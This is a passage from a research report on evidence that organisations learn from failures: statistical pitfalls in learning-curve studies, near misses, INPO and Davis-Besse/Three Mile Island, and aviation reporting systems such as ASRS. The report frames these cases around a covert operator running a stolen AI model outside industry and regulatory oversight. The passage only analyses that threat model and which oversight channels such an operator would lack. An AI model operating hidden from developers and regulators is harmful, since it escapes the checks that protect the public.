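But the machine does not fail more often as its successes accumulate. Each group starts with four more successes on record than the one before, which alone would raise the predicted chance of failure by 4 × 0.2, or 0.8, so β₂ must be −0.8 to cancel the increase. A researcher would conclude that every failure makes the next one 80 percentage points less likely, although the machine fails exactly as often in its last hundred attempts as in its first.

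Real failures come at irregular intervals, so the groups differ in length, but all of them except perhaps the last still end with a failure. Bennett and Snyder call this the "induced slope" effect and note that adding variables to the equation may weaken or remove it.

A separate difficulty, the unit root problem, makes chance results look significant. In a running total, a lucky or unlucky stretch early in the record affects every later value. Researchers normally call an estimate significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone should produce such a result only 5% of the time. When Bennett and Snyder used running totals in simulated data, chance produced such a result about half the time.

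Bennett and Snyder then turned to real records of liver transplants in the United States, counting an operation as a failure if the patient died within a day. The usual equation seemed to show strong learning. Each past death at a transplant centre was associated with a fall of about 0.17 percentage points in the risk to later patients, which is large relative to the average risk of 1.18%. They also assigned the deaths to patients at random 1,000 times and reran the equation each time. The average apparent effect was 0.35 percentage points, about twice that in the real data. Because randomly assigned deaths produced a larger effect, the original result is no evidence that surgeons learned anything.

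### Better designs, and which studies are in doubt

Bennett and Snyder recommend counting only a fixed number of recent attempts, such as the last five, and including either failures or successes but not both. On random data, this method showed no learning on average. When they built learning into the data, with each recent failure lowering the risk by one percentage point, the method recovered that figure.

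An analysis of nearly 112,000 transplants at 154 centres using this method found no sign of learning. A patient's risk of dying within a day was about 70% higher if the previous patient at the centre had died within a day, though the estimate was imprecise. Deaths further back made no clear difference. The increase may just reflect bad spells at a centre that last longer than one operation. The method would also miss improvements at a centre that takes a year to investigate a death and change its procedures, because it looks only at the next ten operations.

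Bennett and Snyder list four published studies with equations of the problematic kind, including the launch study, the 2007 railroad study and Haunschild and Sullivan's work on airlines. The launch result is the most doubtful of these three because Madsen and Desai used running totals of both successes and failures. The railroad study used logarithms of operating and accident experience, which could change the size of the distortion. Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the last three years, which is close to what Bennett and Snyder recommend, and their main finding concerns the variety of causes. Bennett and Snyder did not rerun any of the studies and say they have not refuted them.

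The critique won the 2026 Best Paper Award from Strategy Science, the journal that published it. The awards committee said that without the proposed remedies, qualitative studies are more informative than the large statistical ones. More than two dozen works have cited the critique, but nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal.

Later researchers have mostly moved on to asking when organisations learn. Park, Lehman and Ramanujam (2023), in *Driven to Distraction*, call the evidence on whether organisations learn from failure "inconclusive and even conflicting". Using accident reports from US gas pipeline operators between 2002 and 2012, they found that attributing a failure to human error affects learning, and that learning from such failures has unintended drawbacks as well as benefits. Madsen and Desai have become more cautious too. *Change at Last, but When Does Change Last*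 (2024) starts from the observation that organisations do not always retain the lessons of failure, and that some repeat the same mistakes.

### Does the critique reach others' failures?

The findings about other organisations' failures matter most to a covert operator, but Bennett and Snyder tested only what organisations seem to learn from their own. Their argument does not easily extend to learning from others. The induced slope appears because an organisation's own failure is both the outcome under study and the event that adds one to its count of past failures. If we instead group an airline's flights by the number of accidents at other airlines, a group can end without an accident at that airline.

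The unit root problem should be weaker for the same reason, as long as one airline's luck has little to do with another's. Some distortion is still possible where researchers put an organisation's own running totals in the same equation as everyone else's, because all these totals rise together. But the bias exaggerates learning from one's own failures, so it cannot easily explain the 2025 finding that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own.

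Learning from one's own failures is also easy to confuse with luck. An airline that has an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not it learns anything. This confusion is much less likely when an airline improves after other airlines' accidents.

Studies of others' failures have a more familiar weakness, which is that general improvement over time can look like learning. The number of past accidents in an industry can only grow. If aircraft, training and regulation improve over the same years, accident rates will fall as that number rises, even if airlines learn nothing from each other's accidents. Madsen and colleagues compared each airline with itself, but this does not remove a trend that all airlines share. A convincing test would need to compare airlines that heard about an accident with airlines that did not.

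So the findings on others' failures are more reliable than those on organisations' own failures, though they come from only a few studies of American airlines and railroads. I would not rely much on any estimate of how much more organisations learn from one than from the other.

### Near misses that reassure people

In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch. The shuttle completed its mission, and NASA barely investigated. Early the next year foam broke off during the launch of Columbia, which led to the loss of the shuttle and its seven crew. Within months investigators had gone through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes, as strategy+business recounts. The technical warning had been much the same both times, but NASA treated the first flight as a success because it had ended well.

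NASA could learn about the foam on Atlantis without a network because the shuttle was its own, so the case shows that having the information is not enough. It also suggests that operators can easily misread their own near misses, which are the main evidence a covert operator would have.

People naturally see near misses as successes rather than as signs that something is wrong, according to research by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and others that Madsen describes in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*. Once a risky practice has worked a few times, it starts to look safe. On 5 March 2000 the pilots of Southwest Flight 1455 flew a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk" into Burbank, California. The approach had worked before, even though the runway was short for a Boeing 737. This time the aircraft went through a metal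 blast fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station.

Experiments on failure in general are also discouraging. Fishbach (2026) reviews them in *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* and concludes that people learn less from failure than from success, even when the failure contains more information. Other psychologists have objected that the participants may have been sticking to their first answers. In a reply in *Psychological Science*, the original researchers accept that this explains some of the experiments but not the first design. Fishbach also finds that people learn more from failing than from instruction alone. If the same is true of engineers, they will learn less from a written account of someone else's accident than from an accident of their own. These experiments involve individuals, though, and an organisation can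 have procedures that make up for what its members would overlook.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied airlines to test whether near misses mislead organisations outside the laboratory. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety*, the near misses included a crew member becoming incapacitated, faulty cockpit displays, poor handling of the aircraft as it slowed after landing, congestion on taxiways, and false alarms. Airlines improved only after near misses in which the danger was obvious.

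Airlines learned from a near miss only when it belonged to a category that people already recognised and they knew that events in that category had caused accidents before. This matters for an isolated operator because operators learn what causes accidents, and so which of their own near misses to take seriously, mostly from other operators' accidents. If the company in the invented hospital case had known that the same kind of deletion had killed a patient elsewhere, it would have found its June near miss much harder to dismiss. A covert operator can learn some of this from published accounts of accidents, but only if they describe the failure well enough for its engineers to recognise it.

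More data does not solve the problem of interpretation. Georgetown University gives one month's counts from four airports where radar and similar systems track aircraft on the ground. No aircraft collided on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision:

| Airport | Near collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5 |
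| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30 |

Georgetown University's account puts Atlanta's rate 31% above that of Minneapolis–St Paul, but by these counts Atlanta's rate is about 11% lower. The researchers ask whether Atlanta's high rate means that a collision is more likely there or that controllers and pilots are good at keeping aircraft close together safely, a question that applies better to Memphis. Answering it would require looking at the individual events.

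Airlines may well be the industry best placed to learn from near misses. Madsen says they pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, yet they learned from only some of them. He cites a figure that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, which is too many to investigate them all. An AI operator with millions of runs would also have trouble deciding which oddities deserve attention, and would have less accident history to guide the choice.

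### Nobody in these studies was isolated

Everyone in these studies had access to information about others' failures. The US airlines all worked under the same regulator and could read the same public accident reports. The railroads knew about one another's accidents and received recommendations from the same agencies. The surgeons who learned from colleagues' failures worked in the same building. The studies can show that organisations with this access improved after others' failures, but they have no comparison group without it.

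Most of these studies also don't show how the lessons arrived. When one airline improves after another's accident, its engineers may have telephoned their counterparts, the manufacturer may have sent a bulletin, the regulator may have ordered an inspection, or someone may have read a newspaper. A covert operator could still learn from the newspaper but would lose the other three channels. The airline studies don't separate the effects of these channels, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the improvement a covert operator would lose.

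The 2025 railroad study comes closest to separating them, and its findings are mixed for a covert operator. Much of what the railroads learned came through recommendations, which an outsider may be able to read. The rest came through regulation. A regulator can require a railroad to make a change it would rather put off, but it cannot require anything of an operator it does not know exists.

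## The nuclear record: INPO after Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, and the crew recovered without serious harm. On 28 March 1979 a valve with the same function stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors. Its engineers had investigated the first event and some had understood the danger, but the company did not warn its other customers. American utilities founded INPO nine months after the accident, partly so that such warnings would reach other operators.

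### What happened at Davis-Besse

In reactors of this type, water carries heat away from the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The pressuriser, a tank of water with steam above it, controls the pressure, and a relief valve opens if the pressure rises too far. In the 1970s, operators also used the water level in the pressuriser to judge how much water the whole system held.

That level can mislead them. If the relief valve sticks open, water escapes and the pressure falls until water elsewhere in the system starts to boil. The steam pushes water into the pressuriser, so the level rises while the reactor is losing water. A crew that trusts the level will think the reactor has too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that are replacing the loss.

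The Davis-Besse crew throttled back the emergency pumps while a relief valve was stuck open, according to testimony by Joseph Kelly, one of the Babcock & Wilcox engineers who investigated, in the *Transcript of Proceedings* of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979). The reactor was running at 7–9% of full power when a false signal cut off water to a steam generator. Pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and failed to close. The emergency pumps started automatically, and the crew throttled them back when the pressuriser level rose. After about 20 minutes the crew realised the valve was open and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The level later fell as the steam collapsed, and the crew restarted the pumps and regained control. At Three Mile Island the operators took more than two hours to discover the open valve.

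Kelly described the event to about 30 colleagues. Afterwards Bert Dunn, who managed the company's emergency cooling unit, told him cutting back the pumps in other circumstances could have damaged the core. Davis-Besse had another event involving the pumps in October, and Kelly went to see the instructors who trained operators on the company's simulator. They assured him they taught crews to check pressure and temperature as well as level. On 1 November he sent seven colleagues a memo that proposed written guidance for customers and asked for their thoughts, but none of them replied.

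Frank Walters in the customer service department replied to Kelly that the Davis-Besse crew had acted correctly given its training, which assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction. Kelly thought Walters had misunderstood, because the instructors had told Kelly otherwise, but he did not go back to Walters or the instructors to resolve the contradiction. If Walters was right, any crew with the same training could make the same mistake.

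Kelly took the problem to Dunn, who wrote two memos about it in February 1978. In the second, Dunn described an agreement with customer service on the wording of new instructions, so Kelly assumed that customers would receive them. The company had a formal system for raising safety concerns, but Kelly had not used it because he wasn't sure the problem qualified. The instructions would have been simple, and Kelly agreed under questioning that leaving the pumps on would have had no real adverse consequences.

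### Why the other plants got no letter

In June 1979 an investigator from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, telephoned Babcock & Wilcox to ask about its warnings to customers. According to notes of the call from the NRC (1979), the company had considered the Davis-Besse event unique to that plant for three reasons:

- The control system that started the event existed only at Davis-Besse.
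- The relief valve had repeatedly opened and closed because a relay was missing.
- The valve came from a different manufacturer than those at the other plants.

The company had not analysed whether a similar sequence could occur at its other plants. All three reasons concern why the valve stuck. They are irrelevant to what followed, because any stuck valve could produce the same misleading level and lead a crew to cut back the pumps.

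The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and that the company had not told its customers. Each utility therefore saw an isolated fault instead of the pattern visible to the supplier. Three Mile Island had a stuck valve a year before the accident. The plant then installed an indicator light, but it showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, which added to the confusion during the accident.

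Babcock & Wilcox sometimes wrote to its customers about incidents, but only when its own staff thought an event was relevant to other plants. After a dropped light bulb caused an incident at the Rancho Seco plant in California in March 1978, the company sent letters about it to all its utilities except the owner of Three Mile Island, with which it had already discussed the material. An NRC task group also considered whether the Rancho Seco event was relevant elsewhere. It decided that the event was not a general problem because no other Babcock & Wilcox plant had the same arrangement for starting its auxiliary pumps.

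After the accident, Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, was asked what the agency would have done with the company's analysis. In *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, Denton (1980) answered that if the NRC had received a warning as explicit as Dunn's first memo, it would have told utilities to caution their crews against stopping the pumps early. He said that with about a year to act, the agency could have largely avoided the accident's consequences. He called this answer highly subjective and noted that the warning would not have prevented other errors that day, such as leaving the auxiliary water supply shut off.

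Another reason to discount Denton's estimate is that the NRC had already lost track of the concern once and could have done so again. Its staff had raised the possibility that the pressuriser level could confuse operators, and the President's Commission found that the matter "fell between the cracks" there as well.

Denton also thought that the NRC would have given high priority to a warning from Babcock & Wilcox or a utility, and much lower priority to one that neither had endorsed. An earlier draft of the memo concluded that the NRC would have assessed an unendorsed warning too slowly to prevent the accident. A covert operator that sent an anonymous warning about a shared fault could expect the same low priority, and would probably wait longer for a published remedy.

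Even a letter to Three Mile Island might not have reached the control room. The analysts who screened other plants' reports for Three Mile Island had no nuclear background and no instructions for screening them. They sometimes took months to pass a report on, and the person responsible for it in the training department often took several more months to read it. Operators had one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants. Three Mile Island was a legal, well-connected plant, but it learned little from the rest of the industry.

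### How SEE-IN handled an event

The industry's remedy was the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network, or SEE-IN. A utility-backed safety centre began work on it shortly after the accident, and INPO took over its management in 1981. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN)* (1982) divides the process into eight steps:

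1. A utility reports an event at its plant.
2. The utility and INPO screen the event. If it is significant, INPO posts a short notice on Nuclear Notepad, a computer network that connects the members.
3. The utility and its equipment suppliers provide more detail on causes and possible consequences.
4. The utility, INPO and the suppliers carry out an "action analysis", an in-depth study of possible remedies.
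5. INPO sends the results to all the utilities, usually with recommendations. A red report needs immediate attention, a yellow one prompt attention and a green one normal attention.
6. Each utility decides how the recommendations apply to its own plants and makes the changes.
7. The utilities and INPO provide feedback on those changes. INPO's plant inspections include a check on what the utility did.
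8. INPO periodically assesses whether the whole process works.

Most of the raw material came from reports that the law already required. American plants filed about 4,900 event reports with the NRC in 1981, up from 900 in 1973, and participating utilities mailed copies to INPO at the same time.

An INPO reviewer compared each report with a list of criteria. At least three of them fit the 1977 event at Davis-Besse: it could have been a greater threat under different plant conditions, it unfolded in an unexpected way, and the crew erred because they fundamentally misunderstood how the plant behaved. Any one of these would have sent the event to action analysis, unless another organisation was already dealing with it adequately. The reviewers also considered how "generic" an event was, meaning whether it could occur "even with different details of design or procedures". Under that definition,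 Babcock & Wilcox's three reasons would not have settled whether the event was generic. But INPO wrote the criteria after Three Mile Island, so it is unsurprising that they catch the precursor to that accident, and they may do less well with a precursor that looks quite different.

If the first reviewer judged an event not significant, a second reviewer screened it independently, and INPO closed the case only if both agreed. If each reviewer missed one important event in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss one in a hundred. The real benefit was probably smaller, because the reviewers had similar expertise and started from the same report.

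That report often had too little detail. INPO acknowledged that even a seemingly simple event could have obscure safety implications, and that a reviewer might only sense that something was missing. Each utility therefore named a contact whom INPO could phone with questions. If INPO heard about an important event that a utility had not posted, it called the contact and asked for an entry on Nuclear Notepad. If the utility did not plan to write one, INPO asked permission to post a preliminary notice itself.

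A covert operator would find these calls especially hard to replace. A public report contains what its writer thought important, and a reader with a different system may need to know something else. Kelly's investigation shows how much a follow-up question can matter. If he had asked Walters what the training assumed, or taken Walters's memo back to the instructors, he might have learned that other crews were likely to make the same mistake.

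INPO expected 3–4% of events to reach action analysis, which at 5,000 reports a year would be 150 to 200 events, not all of which would lead to recommendations. INPO also kept the remaining reports and looked for patterns, since an event that was unimportant by itself could become important if it recurred. Nine stuck relief valves would have been an obvious example of such a pattern. After a major event, INPO sent a team to the plant for two to five days to interview staff and collect data.

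Most of each utility's saving came from the screening. The NRC's *Use of INPO See-in Program (Generic Letter No. 82-04)* (1982) noted that it would be expensive for any one utility to screen several thousand reports a year. At an hour per report, screening 5,000 would occupy two or three engineers full time, not counting any investigation of events. A lone operator could have obtained the raw reports from the NRC's public document room, but it would have had to screen them itself, without a contact to call. The NRC also warned that SEE-IN would reach its full potential only if all the utilities supplied information and acted on what they received.

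INPO later pooled equipment data as well as event reports. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear (Information) Power*, describes a database of component failures from the whole American fleet. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used its records from 1998 to 2007 to study the emergency diesel generators that power a plant's safety systems when the grid fails. They could compare manufacturers and identify which components most often prevented a generator from starting. Plant owners also use the database to estimate the risk of an accident, because a single reactor has too few failures to base an estimate on. Lochbaum's praise for the database is somewhat more credible because he then worked at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry.

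INPO also collects solutions that have worked and shares them as good practices, which the NRC generally does not do in its public notices. But Lochbaum could not cite any of INPO's operating experience reports because INPO keeps them confidential, a practice that a court ruling has protected.

### Inspections and the closed room

SEE-IN could recommend a change, but each utility decided whether to make it. INPO pressured the utilities through inspections. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, describes these inspections most fully and discusses whether the oil industry should copy INPO. Its figures are for about 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

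INPO inspected each site every 24 months with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two weeks writing its report. Staff on loan took what they had seen back to their own plants, so the inspections spread knowledge in both directions. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

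INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of the grades were 1s, 40–50% were 2s and 10–15% were 3s or 4s. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At an annual conference, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and the others could offer to lend staff. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1.

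The secrecy let INPO be blunt. An executive could admit a weakness to 25 people who had similar problems without also telling investors, journalists and lawyers. INPO still met the regulator, the NRC, four times a year to discuss trends, and notified it of serious problems at particular plants.

Insurance added financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the industry, covered damage and interruptions at the plants. Its representatives could look at the INPO grades but not take copies, and sites with the best grades paid lower premiums. Each plant owner had to be an active INPO member or, if it left, promptly notify the insurer and show how it would get equivalent oversight. No owner had ever left, but if one had, the insurer's board would soon have discussed withdrawing that owner's coverage.

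INPO was also expensive to run. In 2010 it had about 400 employees, including about 60 on long-term loan, and a budget of $99 million, or nearly $1 million per reactor. It matched industry salaries so that its inspectors would know as much as the people they inspected. A covert operator might be able to afford a few such experts, but it could not borrow staff from competitors or send its own to inspect other sites.

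INPO's pressure had its best-known success at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO found the company's response inadequate and followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan for restarting the plant, and several senior executives lost their jobs in 1988.

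The case shows that an industry body can act against one of its own members. But peer pressure alone was not enough. INPO knew about the problems for years before the company's leadership changed, and the regulator, not INPO, closed the plant.

Operators outside the United States have a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They founded it in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident, to exchange event reports and send teams to review one another's plants. It extends the exchange to countries with different regulators and reactor designs, but, as with INPO, its reviews are confidential and its members have to open their plants to visitors.

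### Why the utilities cooperated

Companies do not usually show their weaknesses to one another. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why nuclear utilities did. After Three Mile Island, utility executives came to believe that another serious accident at any American plant could destroy the industry. Each company's future therefore depended on the worst operator, and all had a reason to find that operator and make it improve. Rees argued that INPO gradually turned this shared interest into a set of professional standards, which managers followed partly because they cared what their peers thought of them. The threat of NRC action backed up the peer pressure, as it did at Peach Bottom.

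This account fits what utilities did. They paid for INPO, lent it staff and accepted its grades, although nobody could legally compel them to join. However, the account is based mainly on a close study of one industry, so it explains how cooperation could arise there but not how often a shared threat produces it.

AI developers would also share a threat with anyone running a stolen model, because a disaster caused by the stolen copy could damage every developer's reputation and lead to new restrictions on all of them. Developers would therefore have good reason to want the thief to operate safely, just as utilities wanted Philadelphia Electric to. But INPO could visit Peach Bottom, grade it and confront its executives, whereas developers cannot pressure an operator or lend it an engineer without knowing who it is.

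### Did INPO make reactors safer?

*Changing Business as Usual* reports that between 1980 and 2010 the American nuclear industry made its plants more efficient, significantly reduced the number of automatic emergency shutdowns per year, and cut "collective radiation accident rates" to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. The quoted phrase probably refers to the total radiation dose that workers receive, which is one of the measures INPO tracks. The chapter cautiously gives INPO some of the credit for these improvements, saying it "does appear to have helped".

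The improvement has lasted. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 operating reactors in its highest performance category for 2025. That category is too broad to distinguish excellent plants from adequate ones. INPO's 2010 grades separated plants much more finely, but only insiders saw them. *Nuclear industry statistics*, from NukeWorker, a website for people who work in the industry, puts the fleet's 2025 output at 91.4% of the maximum possible. Routine refuelling accounts for most of the shortfall, so American reactors now lose little output to breakdowns.

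None of these measures directly shows how likely a severe accident is. Fewer emergency shutdowns mean that safety systems are needed less often, which is good evidence of better operation. But a plant can run almost continuously while a dangerous fault develops, and high output may even mean that its managers are reluctant to shut it down for inspection.

INPO was also only one of several changes after 1979. The NRC tightened its rules and required every utility to have a procedure for learning from events elsewhere, so some of SEE-IN's apparent effect is due to regulation. Critics thought the regulation was weak. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, written in about 1996, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that utilities had still not made, at 62 or more plants. It also found that the NRC had not verified another 389 that utilities reported as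 complete. If the critics were right, regulation explains less of the improvement, but their figures also reflect badly on INPO, because its members had left known problems unfixed.

The utilities also had a financial reason to improve. A reactor costs a great deal to build and earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner has reason to prevent breakdowns whether or not anyone grades the plant. But the NRC's chair warned in 1996 that competition in the electricity industry might lead companies to cut spending until they compromised safety. The profit motive should strongly affect shutdowns and output, so improvements in these are weaker evidence that INPO worked than a fall in accident precursors would be.

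Equipment and the mix of plants changed too. The industry worked for decades to standardise designs and operations, and it replaced older components with better ones. The number of operating reactors fell from 110 in the mid-1990s to 104 in 2010 and 95 in 2025. If the plants that closed performed worse than average, their closure would have raised the fleet's average even if nobody had learned anything.

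An operator can also improve greatly without a network of this kind. From 1915 to 1963 the US Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After losing the *Thresher* in 1963, it introduced a strict system of certification and audits called SUBSAFE, and by 2011 it had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine. A covert operator could copy some of these methods. But the Navy had a large fleet and about 16 losses of its own to learn from, and it separated the people who checked safety from those responsible for cost and schedule, which is hard to do in a small group.

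All the American utilities joined INPO and faced the same regulator, so there are no similar utilities outside INPO to compare them with. The evidence that INPO mattered comes mainly from how it worked. SEE-IN corrected specific failures that had kept the Davis-Besse warning from spreading, and INPO demonstrably changed the management of at least one plant. INPO therefore probably contributed to the improvement, but we don't know how much.

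### Davis-Besse again

In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that boric acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor. The plant uses the acid in its cooling water, which had leaked through cracked nozzles in the lid. By then INPO had existed for more than 22 years, and the plant's owner was a member.

Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) recounts that in August 2001 the NRC asked plants to inspect their nozzles for this kind of cracking by 31 December. An NRC official later insisted that the deadline was a request, not a legal requirement. By late autumn, all plants except Davis-Besse and one other had done the inspections. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but the agency never issued it. According to David Lochbaum, senior regulators overrode their own engineers' safety concerns and let the plant keep running. The campaign group NIRS argues that,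 under the NRC's own risk guidelines, the agency could not rule out that the delay was too risky to permit.

Unlike in 1977, the information had reached the plant, but both the owner and the regulator put off acting on it. Membership in a sharing network therefore does not guarantee safety. Because INPO's grades are confidential, outsiders cannot easily judge whether its inspectors missed the problem or found it and failed to persuade the owner.

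Nearly all the other plants heeded the nozzle warning and inspected on time. A covert operator with a similar fault might have read the same warning, since the NRC publishes its bulletins, and a careful one would have inspected. But if the operator had chosen to wait, nobody outside would have known that an inspection was overdue.

Known problems also tend to come back. Lochbaum observes that very few reports of operating experience describe something new and most are sequels to earlier ones. One example is a problem with the pits that collect water for emergency cooling. The NRC declared it resolved in 1985, but it had reappeared four times by September 1995, according to the Project on Government Oversight. In 2003 the NRC warned plants again that debris could block the pits. Changes in staff, equipment or procedure can undo a fix, and so can a later fix. Repeated warnings and inspections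 help an open operator notice this, but a covert operator would have to keep checking its old fixes without outside reminders.

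## The aviation record: confidential reports and pooled flight data

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud and turbulence. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance six weeks earlier, at night, and narrowly missed the same mountain.

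The United crew realised after landing how close they had come and reported it to their airline's new internal reporting programme. United warned all its own pilots but had no means of warning TWA's, as NASA's *Half a Million Incident Reports Later* (2001) recounts. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Connell, 2017) adds that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also received the information at the time, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* states that it stayed within United. If Connell is right, the warning reached an agency that dealt with every airline and still went no further, much like the concern about pressuriser levels that the NRC lost track of before Three Mile Island.

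United handled its near miss well, but that did not protect another airline's passengers. The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened on 15 April 1976 and is still running.

### How a report travels through ASRS

The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. It started a reporting programme in May 1975 and soon recognised that people would hesitate to describe their mistakes to an agency that could punish them. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports. NASA does aviation research and wanted the reports for its own studies of human error. It runs the system with FAA funding.

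Anyone involved in aviation can report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. Suppose a first officer sets the wrong altitude and her aircraft climbs 600 feet above the level a controller assigned, but nobody is hurt. She fills in a form on NASA's website, entering her name, address and telephone number in the identification strip at the top and explaining what happened and why in the rest. Her report is confidential but not anonymous, because NASA knows at first who sent it.

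Two analysts read each report within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired. If a report points to a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, they send an alert message without names to an organisation that can correct it. NASA cannot order the correction. The analysts also look for other reports of the same event, such as one from the controller, and combine them into a single record.

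Some reports then get a fuller analysis. NASA and the FAA have agreed on a list of serious events that always get one, including near midair collisions and loss of control. An analyst may telephone the first officer. She might have written that she set the wrong altitude but left out that she had followed an instruction meant for another aircraft with a similar call sign. Like INPO's calls to utilities, this call can recover a detail that she did not think important. Analysts could not make it if reports were anonymous.

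NASA then returns the identification strip to the first officer and keeps no copy. Analysts take out the airline's name and anything else that might identify her, and make the date and time less precise. After a final check, they put the record in a public database and destroy the original report. Anyone can search the database or read the monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, which prints excerpts.

This protects the reporter well, but nobody can ask her a new question a year later. It also hides faults specific to one airline, as Tamuz observed.

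### What the immunity covers

The first officer has two legal protections. Under the first, a federal regulation forbids the FAA to use her report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. But the FAA might learn about the climb in another way, for instance from radar. It could then still find that she broke the rules. The second protection would spare her a fine or suspension if she met four conditions, which Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, sets out:

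- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacked the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA had not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is her proof. The finding still stands, and because of the finding, the five-year condition denies her this protection if she makes another mistake soon afterwards.

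Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA warns that it passes reports of either to the responsible authorities with the reporter's name still attached. Terms like these are meant for people who work legally and make an honest mistake, so they would not protect a covert operator whose whole operation was a deliberate crime.

### From 400 reports a month to 10,000

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at the start and 3,065 in February 2001. The yearly total rose from 45,603 in 2007 to 91,970 in 2016 and 107,879 in 2019. It fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic stopped much of the world's flying, and recovered to 106,087 in 2023. NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimates up to about 126,000 reports a year, based on the intake in the first eight months of 2025. By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety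 Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

Processing the reports costs ASRS about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each. INPO's 2010 budget was more than 30 times larger, but INPO also inspected plants and pressed their owners to improve, while ASRS only reads the reports it receives and passes them on.

Most reports no longer come directly from the people who wrote them. In the 2025 estimate, airlines forward 85% of all reports electronically from their own reporting programmes. This forwarding probably accounts for much of the growth in reports since 2007, so that growth is weak evidence of whether flying has become more or less dangerous.

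### Airline programmes, pooled flight data and CHIRP

The airlines' own programmes have a confusingly similar name, Aviation Safety Action Program, or ASAP. Under ASAP, the first officer would report to her employer. A committee with members from management, the union and the FAA would decide whether to accept the report and what to do about it. The airline could not discipline her on the basis of an accepted report, and the law would protect the report from public disclosure. An airline that runs such a programme has to let its regulator and its union examine its mistakes, but in return it learns about faults specific to its own operations.

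Small companies can share a reporting programme. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) describes one for charter operators. Its 292 members filed 1,072 reports in the first half of 2025, an average of fewer than four each.

Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which began in 2007, pools data recorded by aircraft as well as written reports. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), airlines submit recordings from their aircraft, and a contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details and combines the recordings with radar and weather data. ASIAS now holds recordings from more than 32 million flights. It grew from 42 participants in 2012 to over 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

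A participant must hand over data it would normally keep secret from competitors. It can then compare itself with other airlines and request analyses of the combined data, though one airline told investigators that its data took three to six months to appear. Outsiders have very little access. Even the NTSB may request information only about specific accidents involving US airlines, and it needs the ASIAS board's approval for each request and again before publishing anything.

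Britain's CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme founded in 1982, is closer to ASRS. An independent charity runs it, so the regulator does not receive the reports. Reporters give their names, and the staff pass a concern to an airline or the regulator only with the reporter's consent and without the name. CHIRP publishes a selection of reports that anyone can read. It cannot waive penalties as the FAA does, so it depends on reporters trusting it to keep their names secret.

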